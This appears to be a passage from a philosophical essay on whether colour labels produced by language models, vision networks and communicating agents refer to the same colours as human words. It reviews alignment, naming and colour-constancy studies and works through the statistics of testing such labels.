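In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) used this method to compare people with two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The 426 people with typical colour vision, whom the researchers call colour-neurotypical, and 257 with red-green colour deficiency saw pairs of colours from a set of 93 and rated from 0 to 7 how different they looked. The researchers averaged the ratings within each group.

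The models received hex codes instead of seeing the colours. A hex code writes a colour's RGB values as six characters, so pure red is FF0000. In the prompt, the researchers explained that people had described pairs of colours by these codes, and asked for a rating on the same scale. They gave each model every pair five times and averaged the answers. They also calculated distances directly in RGB and LAB, to check whether the models might simply be applying a standard colour formula.

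The table compares each structure with that of the neurotypical participants. Guessing would match about one colour in 93, or 1.08 per cent.

| Compared with neurotypical participants | Correlation of distances | Colours matched out of 93 | Matching rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 | 91.4 |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 | 11.8 |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Colour-deficient participants | 0.57 | 7 | 7.5 |

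LAB's correlation is close to GPT-4's, but LAB matched only 4 colours, so GPT-4 wasn't just calculating LAB distances. GPT-3.5 matched few colours exactly but, unlike LAB, it tended to pair a colour with a similar one. GPT-4 Vision, which rated patches of colour instead of codes, had a slightly lower matching rate than GPT-4 with text.

GPT-4's result shows that distances alone can be enough to pair almost all the colours in two structures, so human colour space must be irregular enough for the method to work. The result is less informative about GPT-4's internal structure, because the researchers measured its ratings, not its internal states. Kawakita and colleagues say it is unclear whether GPT-4 represents colours internally as people do. The prompt also mentioned how people describe colours, so the model may have been predicting what a person would say.

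The ratings were also not independent of human labels. The alignment method used no information about which colour was which, but GPT-4 was trained on text in which people discuss colours and their codes. The researchers add that the close match may be partly due to language, since the participants came from an English-speaking region and the models were probably trained mainly on English.

A low matching rate also doesn't prove that two structures are dissimilar overall. Moving one of 93 colours changes only 92 of the 4,278 distances, but these include one distance from every other colour. Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, similarly argues that a single difference in a structure changes relationships throughout it. For the colour-deficient participants, reds and greens are unusually close together. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is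 my "red" your "red"?*, think this local difference probably caused the alignment to fail even though the overall structures are similar. In their simulations, pairs of structures with correlations of about 0.7 had matching rates from almost perfect to chance.

In the 2025 study, the researchers also repeatedly drew two separate groups of 128 neurotypical participants and aligned their structures. On average, 51 per cent of the colours matched. The average was 57 per cent for pairs of colour-deficient groups, but only 3.8 per cent for a neurotypical group and a colour-deficient group. The colour-deficient groups agreed with one another, so their ratings weren't just noisy.

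The figures of 91.4 and 51 per cent are not directly comparable, so they don't show that GPT-4 is more like people than people are like one another. The 2024 comparison used the average of all 426 neurotypical participants, which should be less noisy than an average of 128, and the two studies estimated distances differently. All the human figures also describe groups, so we can't tell from these studies whether two ordinary speakers would align. Each participant rated at most 162 pairs, and the researchers estimate that aligning individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each.

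Both GPT models date from 2023, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) applies the method to the emotions that video clips evoke, comparing people with multimodal models. *MIRROR* (2026) uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance to align relations between concepts in language with those in images. Neither shows whether the colour result would hold for models from 2025 and 2026.

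### Speakers who fail to align and a model that succeeds

The matching rates disagree with ordinary judgements about who means the same thing by a word. The colour-deficient group matched the neurotypical group on only 7 colours, while GPT-4 matched it on 85. Yet most people would say that a colour-deficient man uses "red" for the same property as his neighbours and sometimes misapplies it, whereas philosophers dispute whether GPT-4's words refer to anything.

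This is unsurprising on the usage view, because colour-deficient speakers share their community's word "red", which refers to red even if they judge colour similarities differently. If training passes on the reference of human words, the word "red" in GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's output also refers to red, even though GPT-3.5 matched only 11 colours. In that case, the matching rate measures how well a system has learned to compare colours as people do.

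Alignment isn't the test on views that base reference on responses to the world either. GPT-4 responded to colour codes, which are reliably connected with colours on a screen, so its ratings can carry information about those colours. But the LAB distances depend on the same colours just as reliably, and they failed to align. If a colour-deficient speaker's own responses fix what his word "red" refers to, it may cover some greens as well, but not if the word's function in the community fixes its reference.

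The contrast is most difficult for the structural view. If sharing a word's reference required aligned similarity structures, "red" would refer to the same property for GPT-4 and neurotypical people, but to a different one for colour-deficient people. A supporter could use correlation instead, which is less strict. But by that measure, the LAB formula is closer to neurotypical people (0.71) than colour-deficient people are (0.57).

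She could also object that matching exact shades is too demanding. "Red" covers many shades, so it might be enough to pair reds with reds. GPT-3.5 might do well by this standard, since it tended to pair similar colours. But the colour-deficient groups would probably still do badly. When Kawakita and colleagues aligned them with neurotypical groups in the 2025 study, the correct colour was among the five strongest partners only 11.7 per cent of the time, compared with 5.4 per cent by chance.

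The structural view is stronger if it drops the claim about reference and treats alignment as a matter of how colours look. Kawakita and colleagues interpret their results in roughly this way. They treat alignment as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same colour experiences, and they don't claim that language models are conscious. On this interpretation, colour-deficient people probably experience colours differently from their neighbours, but Block's cases suggest that they could still use "red" to refer to the same property.

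If labels refer only through people, colour-deficient speakers refer to red because they intend to use the word as others do. GPT-4's ratings would be about colours because the researchers asked for colour ratings and read them as such. The researchers could also read distances from the LAB formula as being about the same colours. GPT-4's high matching rate would only be a reason to trust its ratings more when predicting which colours people will find alike.

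## How far machine colour names follow human ones

In the alignment studies, people and language models rated how different two colours were but weren't asked to name them. Naming experiments test labels directly by comparing what a system calls a colour with what people call it. They don't show which colours the system can tell apart before it answers, just as a printout of "red" doesn't show the sorter's three readings. To find that out, researchers have to examine a network's activations or have it match colours without naming them.

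### One-word names for Munsell chips

Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in words. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) repeated Berlin and Kay's naming experiment with six of these models. They showed the models 330 Munsell chips and asked for the most basic, common term for each colour. Each answer had to be a single word, which ruled out "light blue" and "blue-green".

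For 111 strongly coloured chips that are typical of their categories, the answers were judged against the names people gave in an earlier study. For the full set, they were judged against the names predicted by two computational models of human colour naming, NICE and Benavente's model.

| Model | Agreement with people on 111 typical chips (%) | Agreement with NICE on 330 chips (%) | Agreement with Benavente's model on 330 chips (%) |
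|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4.1V | 100 | 77.5 | 76.2 |
| Molmo | 98.1 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| JanusPro | 98.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| InternVL2.5 | 94.2 | 73.8 | 70.0 |
| MiniCPM-V4.5 | 87.5 | 63.7 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 82.7 | 64.7 | 64.7 |

Gomez-Villa and colleagues give narrower ranges in their text, 94 to 98 per cent for the typical chips and 70 to 83 per cent for the full set. These ranges exclude the two weakest models and GLM4.1V's perfect score.

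GLM4.1V named all the typical chips as people do. If NICE and Benavente's model also name those chips that way, GLM4.1V agreed with the two models on only about two-thirds of the remaining chips. Molmo and JanusPro named slightly fewer of the typical chips as people do but did better than GLM4.1V on the full set.

Not every answer that differs from the reference name is a mistake, because NICE and Benavente's model supply one name per chip even where English speakers disagree. The study didn't score individual speakers in the same way, and they might also fall well short of 100 per cent. The six models tested are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training), so we can't tell from these results how the largest current models would do.

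Imel and Zaslavsky ran an English colour-naming study with language models in *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias toward efficient compression* (2025). A later version, *Evolution and compression in LLMs* (2026), reports that the models varied widely in how well they matched English speakers, and that larger models also trained to follow instructions did better.

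### Free names for 957 colours

In their main experiment, Gomez-Villa and colleagues dropped the one-word rule. They showed the models plain squares in 957 colours, most of them less typical than the 111 chips, and asked what the models would call each colour. They collected 100 answers per colour from each model.

All the models had 21 colour terms in common: the eleven basic colour terms of English and peach, magenta, lavender, teal, turquoise, olive, maroon, tan, coral and beige. These terms made up 67.7 per cent of all answers. The share was over 88 per cent for GLM4.1V and MiniCPM, but only about half for Qwen2.5 and JanusPro. Most of the other names were basic terms with a modifier, such as "dark red".

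GLM4.1V labelled a wide range of blues "blue", while Qwen2.5 divided them into "light blue", "blue" and "dark blue". Gomez-Villa and colleagues take this as a sign that Qwen2.5 makes finer distinctions. Its labels may be finer, but GLM4.1V might distinguish the same blues and still give them one name, as people call both a brick and a cherry red.

Qwen2.5 was also much less consistent. For GLM4.1V, 24 names had at least one colour that received that name in all 100 answers. For Qwen2.5, only two did, and only 14 had a colour that received the name at least half the time. This doesn't show that Qwen2.5's words change what they refer to from one answer to the next, because someone who calls a chip "teal" once and "dark turquoise" later may be right both times.

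The researchers also measured how much knowing a colour's hue, saturation or brightness reduces uncertainty about its name, a quantity called mutual information. For the 21 shared terms, hue accounted for 71 to 74 per cent of the total in five of the models, and brightness for 14 to 16 per cent. In Qwen2.5, hue accounted for 58 per cent and brightness for 31 per cent. Qwen2.5 may therefore be more likely than the others to switch names when a colour becomes darker but keeps its hue.

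The calculation probably exaggerates the importance of hue, because the researchers divided hue into 20 steps but saturation and brightness into only 10 each. This doesn't explain the difference between Qwen2.5 and the other models, since the steps were the same for all. There are no matching figures for people, so we can't tell from these shares which model weighs the three properties most like a person.

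Gomez-Villa and colleagues then repeated the experiment in nine other languages and counted the terms that all the models used in each. They found 22 in Chinese, 13 in Spanish, 9 in German, 8 in Russian, 7 each in Italian and Portuguese, and 6 each in French, Japanese and Korean. They attribute the differences mainly to uneven training data. But the count is a poor measure of what most of the models can do, because one model that is weak in a language can remove a word from the list. The French list has no word for green, although green was the colour the models mentioned most often in French. The researchers acknowledge that including less specialised models lowers the count.

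### The same vision with different names

One of Gomez-Villa and colleagues' smaller experiments nearly separates labels from vision. They compared four InternVL models with the same vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers, but language models of different sizes. The 21 shared terms made up 73 per cent of the smallest model's answers, 60 per cent of the 8-billion-parameter model's and 79 per cent of the largest model's. "Brown" made up 10 per cent of the smallest model's answers and 3 per cent of the 8-billion-parameter model's.

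These models resemble two sorters with identical cameras whose makers trained them on names from different languages, except that here all the names were English. On the usage view, "brown" refers to the same colours in each model, and at least one model may be applying it wrongly. If each model's own responses fix what the word refers to, "brown" may refer to different colours in each.

The name also depended on the object, not just its surface colour. When the researchers put the same 957 colours on three-dimensional objects, the shared terms rose from 55 to 90 per cent of Qwen2.5's answers. InternVL3 used modifiers such as "light" in about 54 per cent of its answers about sofas but only 6.4 per cent of those about cubes. These differences needn't be errors, because "blue" and "light blue" can both be true of the same sofa.

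### Choosing a colour for a word

In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) reversed the task by giving people and models a word and asking for a colour. They borrowed the task from a board game whose board shows 480 colours. They used 100 words, including "banana", "winter" and "rage", and each participant chose a colour for 15 of them. The researchers excluded nine of the 325 participants for reporting a colour deficiency.

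One study tested 162 models of the same type as CLIP. For each word, a model's choice was the colour it scored as the best match. A choice counted as a failure if it fell outside the region expected to contain about 95 per cent of human choices. The study calculated a comparable failure rate for people by testing each person's choice against everyone else's.

People failed on 13 per cent of words for plants and 20 per cent of words from popular culture. Average failure rates for six families of models ranged from 5 to 16 per cent for plants and from 19 to 41 per cent for popular culture. Some families failed less often than people did, but this doesn't mean their colours for plants are more accurate, because people's choices vary around a typical colour and a model that always chose that colour would never fail.

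The researchers also compared each model's five best-scoring colours with the human choices as a group. The model families failed this test on 32 to 42 per cent of words for plants and 51 to 71 per cent of words from popular culture. A model can thus choose a typical colour for a word even when its next choices differ from the ones people make.

The models most often chose green for "wheat" and pink for "ruby". For "apple", "toad", "rage" and "winter", they most often chose the same greyish-blue square on the board. This looked roughly right for "winter", because people also chose a blue for that word.

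To test whether some models have a default colour, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues gave them 16 inputs that have no colour, including numbers, words such as "the" and invented words such as "Glimborp". By their main count, 45 of the 162 models mostly chose the greyish-blue square, 44 mostly chose some stronger colour and 73 had no consistent default. The exact numbers are uncertain because another passage in the paper divides the models into four groups and gives different percentages. Even so, if a model chooses blue for "Glimborp", its choice of blue for "winter" is weak evidence that it connects "winter" with any colour.

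The study measures associations between words and colours, not labelling or internal discrimination. Most of the Spanish-speaking participants chose yellow for "tractor", probably because of a popular song about a yellow tractor. But "tractor" doesn't refer to yellow things, and the same people would call a red tractor a tractor. A model could make all the usual human choices in this game and still misapply "yellow" to colour chips.

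### Colour categories in networks that give no names

*Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compared internal structures instead of names. It tested eleven image encoders on the 330 Munsell chips, shown as both flat patches and shaded spheres. The human standard was COLIBRI, a model based on a survey of 2,496 people. COLIBRI represents each colour as a list of 86 numbers, which are the degrees to which the colour belongs to each of 86 overlapping categories. For example, a colour might be mostly dark red but partly red and partly black. These lists let Igali and Shamoi calculate the distance between any two of them.

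They correlated these distances with the distances between the encoder's responses to the same chips. A high correlation might only show that both sets of distances follow those in LAB. The researchers therefore calculated a partial correlation, which removes the part that LAB can explain:

(r₁ − r₂r₃) / √[(1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²)]

Here r₁ is the correlation between the encoder and COLIBRI, r₂ between the encoder and LAB, and r₃ between COLIBRI and LAB. If r₁ is 0.6, r₂ is 0.5 and r₃ is 0.6, the result is 0.3/0.69, or about 0.43. If r₁ were only 0.3, the result would be 0, because the encoder would agree with COLIBRI no more than we would expect from their shared agreement with LAB.

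The table gives the results for the shaded spheres.

| Training task | Encoders | Partial correlation with COLIBRI |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in hidden parts of images | 2 | 0.46 and 0.47 |
| Producing matching outputs for altered versions of an image | 2 | 0.23 and 0.25 |
| Sorting images into categories | 2 | 0.16 and 0.24 |
| Matching images with text | 5 | −0.03 to 0.28 |

The two encoders with the highest scores were masked autoencoders, which had learned only from images. The five that had learned from text did no better than the rest. So an encoder with no colour words can have an internal structure that resembles human colour categories more closely than other encoders' structures do. A supporter of the structural view could say that part of a masked autoencoder's activation space already means red. But on the view that labels refer only through people, the encoder has no label for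 people to use.

The masked autoencoders may lead simply because COLIBRI calculates its degrees from a colour's RGB values, and masked autoencoders learn to reproduce pixels, which are also RGB values. Removing the influence of LAB doesn't remove everything COLIBRI and the autoencoders might share for this reason. Igali and Shamoi also warn that the encoders differ in size, training data and other respects, so they don't claim that the training task caused the difference.

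The encoders were about equal on a coarser test. The researchers used a program to group each encoder's responses into clusters, then compared the clusters with the main COLIBRI categories. All eleven encoders scored between 0.27 and 0.36, on a scale where about 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The ranking of networks also changes with the task. On about 8,000 photographs, the main object's colour was easier to work out from the responses of the encoders trained on text, while the background colour was easier to work out from those of the masked autoencoders. Igali and Shamoi report that Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared sixteen networks with human judgements of colour similarity, and that the results suggest CLIP, which learned from text, comes closest to the fine detail of those judgements. Which network's colours are most like ours depends on whether the standard is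 how people rate similarity or how they divide colours into categories.

Training on language may still affect colour categories. In a conference poster, *Alignment and Refinement*, Gokan and Shapiro (2026) examined the activations of 21 networks, some trained only on images and others on images and language. They report that language strengthened faint colour categories already present in networks trained without it, but didn't create new ones. If so, a label such as "red" may attach to a division that a network could have made without the word.

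### Colour borders from recognising objects

In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* (2022), de Vries and colleagues gave earlier evidence that categories can form without colour names. They took ResNet-18, a network trained to name 1,000 kinds of object in photographs, and replaced its output layer with a new one for colours. They trained only this new layer, on images of a coloured word on a grey background. The words' colours came from a few narrow bands of hue, and the network then had to assign every other hue to one of those bands.

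De Vries and colleagues trained 900 output layers for the network, using four to nine bands of hue in different positions. If the network treats hue as a smooth scale, the border between two bands should lie about midway between them and move with them, but if it has colour categories, the border should stay roughly where it is. Many borders barely moved, and the researchers identified seven stable ones.

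Ten people, including two of the study's authors, then did a similar task. In each of 1,225 trials, a participant saw a colour and chose the most similar of seven others. Most of the stable borders in people's choices were close to the network's. For both people and the network, the categories between red and yellow were narrow and green was the widest. Neither the people nor the network used colour names in this task, so the experiment measured how they told colours apart, not how they labelled them.

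The borders depended on what the network was trained to do, not only on the colours in the photographs. When de Vries and colleagues trained the same kind of network on images from the same collection to tell natural scenes from artificial ones, its colour borders were much less like human ones. They conclude that learning to recognise objects can contribute to colour categories, though they also found that the distribution of colours in the photographs might explain part of the result. Their main tests used only hues at full saturation and brightness, so they provide little evidence about pale or dark colours.

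Engineers could turn a network trained to recognise objects into a paint sorter by training a new output layer on a few chips of each colour. People would supply the word "red", but the sorter would probably apply it to new chips up to a border that the network had largely learned from objects, before anyone gave it colour names. If people put their own border in nearly the same place, the label and the word would agree on most chips not used in training.

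### Words that machines invent

All the labels discussed so far came from people. In some studies, programs called agents instead invent their own words by playing games with one another. People have never used these words, so only the agents' use of them could connect them with human colour words.

In 2005, Luc Steels and Tony Belpaeme published simulations of agents that formed colour categories and agreed on names for them. In one game, an agent had to find a category that separated one colour from several others. In another, a speaker named a colour and a hearer had to guess which colour the speaker meant. Steels and Belpaeme wanted to know how robots could come to share enough categories to communicate with one another and with people.

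Jameson (2005), in *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, objected that the agents had too much human vision built in. Before any game began, the simulation converted each light spectrum into the values it would have for the standard human observer, so all the agents had the same metamers as that observer. Chips P and Q from the earlier calculation, for example, would have looked the same colour to every agent, whatever words the agents invented. Jameson argued that agents with honeybee vision would have formed very different categories.

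She also pointed out that the agents all saw colours identically, whereas a human community includes people with colour deficiencies who share its colour words. In one society, many people see no colours at all, yet they share a practical set of colour categories with their neighbours. The simulations therefore couldn't show how people with different vision come to share a word.

In a reply printed beside hers, Kotchoubey (2005) argued that Steels and Belpaeme had explained shared use of words but not shared reference, which was the harder problem. He warned that agents might form categories very like human ones through processes that have nothing in common with those in the brain. This is a problem mainly for the structural view.

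In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained two neural networks to play a game, which Facebook AI explains in the article *AI names colors much as humans do* (2021). The Speaker saw a colour chip and produced a symbol, which might be called "blap". The Listener received the symbol and had to pick the Speaker's chip from a pair. The Speaker's symbols were random at first, but with training each came to cover a region of colours.

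The researchers varied how similar the two chips were, which produced vocabularies of different sizes. They compared a three-word vocabulary with that of Wobé, a Niger-Congo language, and a five-word one with that of Bauzi, a Papuan language. They also measured how complex each vocabulary was and how accurately it conveyed colours. On these two measures, the networks' vocabularies were distributed much like human ones, close to the theoretical optimum Zaslavsky and colleagues had described. When the networks could use continuous signals instead of separate symbols, they still succeeded at the game but lost this efficiency. Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020) had already found, in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, that two agents could develop nearly optimal colour vocabularies.

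Two vocabularies can be equally efficient and still divide colours in different places. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) found many highly efficient vocabularies that don't closely resemble human ones, and noted that the vocabularies of Chaabouni and colleagues' networks also differ from human ones. Carlsson and colleagues' own networks came closer to human vocabularies when they both communicated and passed their words on to new learners than when they did only one of these.

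So before translating "blap" as "red", we would have to compare the chips each word covers, because an efficient vocabulary doesn't show that the two words match. If "blap" covers red, orange and some browns, no single English word has the same extension, although a word in another language might. Even if two words covered exactly the same chips, they might refer to different properties that those chips share. On a functional theory, "blap" has a reference because it helps the Listener pick the right chip. On the view that labels refer only through people, it refers to nothing until people start to use it, as with "velm" in the warehouse.

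Although these words have no human history, they still depend partly on human colour vision. Jameson's first objection therefore applies to several later studies. For example, in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025) gave their agents colours as LAB coordinates, which are based on the standard observer. These coordinates give the same value to lights that look the same to people, and the distances between them roughly match the differences people see. If the resulting categories resemble human ones, this may be part of the reason.

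Imel and Zaslavsky gave language models invented colour words, assigned at random, and passed the resulting vocabularies on over several generations. *Evolution and compression in LLMs* reports that the models gradually made these vocabularies more efficient, as people do, but only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the range of efficient vocabularies found among people. Although the words were invented, the models had already learned human colour words from text in which people discuss colour, so the experiment can't show how they would name colours without human influence.

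### Human words that drift

In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) first trained speaker and listener networks on about 12,400 colour names that English speakers had used in a game. The networks then played a similar game without human names to learn from, and could change how they used the words. The speaker named one of three colours, and training rewarded both networks when the listener picked the right one.

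The game made the agents better at communicating. With one listener, the share of correct choices rose from 87 to 94 per cent. But the colours that each word covered became more scattered. A word's score is the fraction it covers of the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all its colours, so a lower score means more scattered colours. People averaged 0.32. The agents scored 0.60 after learning from human names, probably because they used only about 14 words. After the game they used about 32 words and scored 0.24.

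When the speaker played with thirty listeners in turn, the score was 0.31, almost the same as for people. But the words had also moved further from their human meanings. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between each word's typical colour for the agents and for people in LAB, a colour space where black and white are 100 apart. The average distance was about 10 before the game, 40 after a game with one listener and 49 with thirty. So the agents' categories had moved away from the human ones even as their shapes became more human. Giving the agents more examples of rare colour words at the start didn't prevent the drift, but it reduced the distance to about 27 with one listener and 28 with thirty.

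Unlike "blap", these words have a history that leads back to English speakers. If that history alone determined what they refer to, the agents' "green" would still refer to green, and the agents would have become worse at applying it. But during the game nobody corrected them by the English standard, and they succeeded whenever the listener picked the right colour. On a functional theory, "green" would therefore refer to something new once the agents relied on it for other colours. The usage view could imply the same, as it does for the name of Kripke's aardvark. A person who read the agents' output without knowing about the game would still take "green" for the English word, and would often pick the wrong chip.

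## What matching labels to conditions can and cannot establish

Zhang and colleagues could tell that their agents' words had drifted because the agents had stopped using them for the same colours as people. When a system does use its labels for the same colours as people, it is harder to tell whether those labels refer to the same things as the human words.

A tester presents some conditions to the system, records the label it gives for each, and compares the labels with what people call the same things. For the paint sorter, a condition is a chip under a particular lamp. The tester also has to choose who names the chips and in what light. If people name the chips by a window but the sorter photographs them under a lamp, some disagreements may come from the difference in light.

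Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, explain why such a test seems relevant to meaning. Most philosophers and linguists treat meaning as a relation between words and the world, and on that view people who fully understand "dog" would use it for all dogs and only dogs. A tester has to check both the "all" and the "only", because a machine that printed "red" for everything would name every red chip correctly. The test therefore also needs chips that aren't red, especially orange and pink ones.

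Lake and Murphy don't consider correct naming enough for word meaning, because they list five abilities that the meaning of a word has to support. One is describing what is in front of the speaker, and the sorter has only part of that ability. It has none of the others, which include responding to requests and changing one's beliefs because of what someone says.

### What a perfect score shows

Suppose the sorter and people agree in all *n* trials. If they disagreed in a proportion *p* of all conditions, the chance of *n* agreements in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate of disagreement that is still reasonably compatible with the result, we set this chance at 5 per cent:

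(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A perfect score therefore shows, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rate of disagreement is below about 2.7 per cent for 111 trials and 0.9 per cent for 330. If the true rate were 3 per cent, 111 agreements in a row would happen only 3.4 per cent of the time. At 2 per cent, they would happen about 11 per cent of the time, so a perfect score on 111 trials doesn't rule out a 2 per cent rate.

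The calculation assumes that the tester draws each trial independently and at random from the conditions the conclusion is about. Hand-picked chips don't meet this requirement. If the 111 typical chips that Gomez-Villa and colleagues used had been a random sample of their full set of 330, GLM4.1V's perfect score on them would have implied less than 2.7 per cent disagreement on the full set. The actual figure was over 22 per cent. Part of the gap may arise because GLM4.1V was compared with people in one case and with computational models of human naming in the other, but typical chips were likely to give a higher score anyway.

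The 330 chips aren't a random sample of colours either. A perfect score would show that the system agrees with people about those chips in that light, but the 0.9 per cent figure wouldn't apply to paint in a warehouse.

Even with random trials, the test can easily miss a rare condition. If the warehouse lamp fails in one trial out of 10,000, a random sample of 330 trials will include no failure about 97 per cent of the time. The tester would need about 30,000 trials without a disagreement to bring the limit down to one in 10,000.

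### Two properties that agree in daylight

We also can't tell from a low rate of disagreement which property the label refers to, because different properties can belong to the same chips. The sorter's "red" might refer to "reflects mostly long wavelengths", meaning that more than half of the chip's total reflectance is in the two longest of the four bands. It might instead refer to "has a high red pixel value", meaning a red reading above 200.

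The table applies them to five chips from earlier calculations. The bluish lamp has half as much energy as daylight in the two longest bands, and the reddish lamp has five times as much. The camera's exposure stays the same throughout.

| Chip | Share of reflectance in the two longest bands (%) | Red value in daylight | Red value under the bluish lamp | Red value under the reddish lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
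| P | 75 | 310 | 155 | 1,550 |
| Q | 74 | 337 | 168.5 | 1,685 |
| T | 77 | 310 | 155 | 1,550 |
| Green chip | 30 | 70 | 35 | 350 |
| Blue chip | 17 | 50 | 25 | 250 |

In daylight, P, Q and T have both properties and the other two chips have neither. If the sorter prints "red" for P, Q and T only, it gets a perfect score whichever property its label follows, and more daylight trials wouldn't show which one that is. Under the bluish lamp, no chip has a high red value, and under the reddish lamp all five do. The lamps don't change the chips' reflectances, so a label that follows reflectance would still pick out P, Q and T.

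Adding more kinds of chip in daylight can rule out some candidates. A white chip that reflects 90 per cent of the light in every band has a red value of 450, so if the sorter doesn't label it red, the "red" label can't simply follow the red value. The orange chip O has both properties, so if the sorter labels it orange, the "red" label follows neither. But these seven chips can't separate some other pairs of candidates. P, Q and T are the only ones with more than 35 per cent of their reflectance in the longest band, and also the only ones with a red reading more than twice the green one.

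One candidate, the rule the sorter applies to its readings, will always fit the labels perfectly, however many chips the tester adds. If that rule agrees with human use on every chip in daylight, only a change in some other condition can reveal a difference between them, as the failing lamp does with chip O.

### Changing the light

In *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*, Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2020) ran a test close to the sorter's case. They generated pictures of objects in a room, gave each object the surface of one of 1,600 Munsell chips, and trained networks to identify the chip. Some networks were trained under only one standard daylight and others under many natural lights. The networks received human cone responses instead of camera readings, so any failure came from the change of light and not from different sensors.

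The published version, *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, reports that the networks trained in one daylight chose the right chip 86 per cent of the time on new pictures in that daylight, whereas guessing would succeed less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The researchers then tested all the networks on 330 of the chips under four coloured lights. The median accuracy per chip was 0 per cent for the networks trained in one daylight and 80 per cent for those trained under many lights.

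So a high score in one light barely predicted performance in another. This counted against the idea that the labels tracked reflectance, but it didn't show that they tracked the light coming off the object instead. If they had, the networks would have chosen chips that differed from the right ones by about as much as the lamp had changed the colour, and most of their errors were larger than the change of light could explain. The test was also stricter than a test of colour words, because a network that chose the wrong one of 1,600 chips might still have chosen one that people call by the same name.

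When Flachot and colleagues pasted an object lit by one of the coloured lights into the room lit by standard daylight, the networks trained under many lights did about as badly as the others had done under the coloured lights. The researchers expected that people couldn't solve this task either. They also cite mathematical arguments that perfect colour constancy is impossible from visual information alone, so nobody should require a machine to name surfaces correctly in every possible scene.

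Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner (2026), in *Human-aligned evaluation of a pixel-wise DNN color constancy model*, had people and a network choose between matching an object's surface and matching the light it reflects. In virtual reality, people memorised a grey lizard under neutral light, spent a minute under one of five lights, and then picked the matching lizard from five. One of these had the same reflectance as the original, and another sent the same light to the eye as the original had under neutral light. Choosing the first counted as 100 per cent constancy, and choosing the second counted as 0 per cent.

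Both people and the network came much closer to the reflectance match in ordinary scenes. When the researchers changed the colours of the indoor surroundings to counteract the lamp, constancy fell by about 75 points for people and 87 for the network. People still use colour words for surfaces even though such a scene can fool them, so the same mistake by a machine in the same scene is poor evidence that its label refers to something else.

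People and the network didn't always make the same mistakes. When Heidari-Gorji and colleagues added coloured objects to an outdoor scene, constancy fell by 11 points for people and 64 for the network. They caution that the network's scores in this condition can vary greatly because its estimates for the different lizards were close together. They had also adjusted part of the network using ordinary versions of the same scenes, so we can't tell how it would do in unfamiliar ones.

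*Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 59 per cent on questions about colour constancy across 153 models. Scores varied widely, and the best models exceeded 90 per cent on constancy tasks overall. Sun and colleagues ask whether a high score reflects real invariance to physical changes or only the range of pictures in training. A model might call a banana yellow under a blue lamp because bananas are usually yellow. Testing it with a banana painted red would distinguish between these explanations.

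A test that varies only the light can make a model seem to recognise materials as well as people do, even if it does worse than people when the shape changes. *AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) tested gloss and metallic appearance rather than colour. People and twelve models saw an object and chose which of two others was made of the same material. When the light changed, the best model was right 80 per cent of the time and people 77 per cent. When the shape changed, that model was right 74 per cent of the time and people 83 per cent.

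### Metamer pairs and borderline chips

A metamer pair, P and Q, can show whether a label follows differences that people can't see, but only if the label's boundary lies between them. The sorter then gives P and Q different names, so it must be relying on a difference that doesn't affect how people use "red".

Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) note in *MAME* that metamers, physically different stimuli that look the same, helped scientists discover that human colour vision depends on three types of sensor. A tester can similarly find out which physically different inputs a machine treats alike. This shows what information the machine can use to assign a label, but several properties may depend on that information, so the test may not establish which of them the label refers to.

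Borderline chips need a different kind of score because people disagree about them. Suppose 60 per cent of speakers call a chip green and 40 per cent call it blue. A system that always says "green" will agree with a randomly chosen speaker 60 per cent of the time. One that says "green" 60 per cent of the time and "blue" otherwise will agree only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The second system matches the speakers' proportions better but gets a lower score. A tester who wants to know whether a system's boundary is as uncertain as the human one should compare the system's proportions of answers with the speakers'.

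Gomez-Villa and colleagues collected repeated answers that show how much this uncertainty can vary between models. JanusPro gave 37 names to at least one colour in at least half of 100 answers, but it gave only two names to a colour in all 100. For InternVL3, the figures were 48 and 29. A model's changing answers aren't the same as disagreement among speakers, though, because speakers who disagree may each be consistent.

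### How things are and how they look

Two identical grey patches can look different if one has a dark background and the other a light one. A model that labels one patch lighter might be describing how the patches look to people, or it might have recognised a famous illusion and repeated what people say about it. In ordinary illusion pictures, both explanations predict the same answer.

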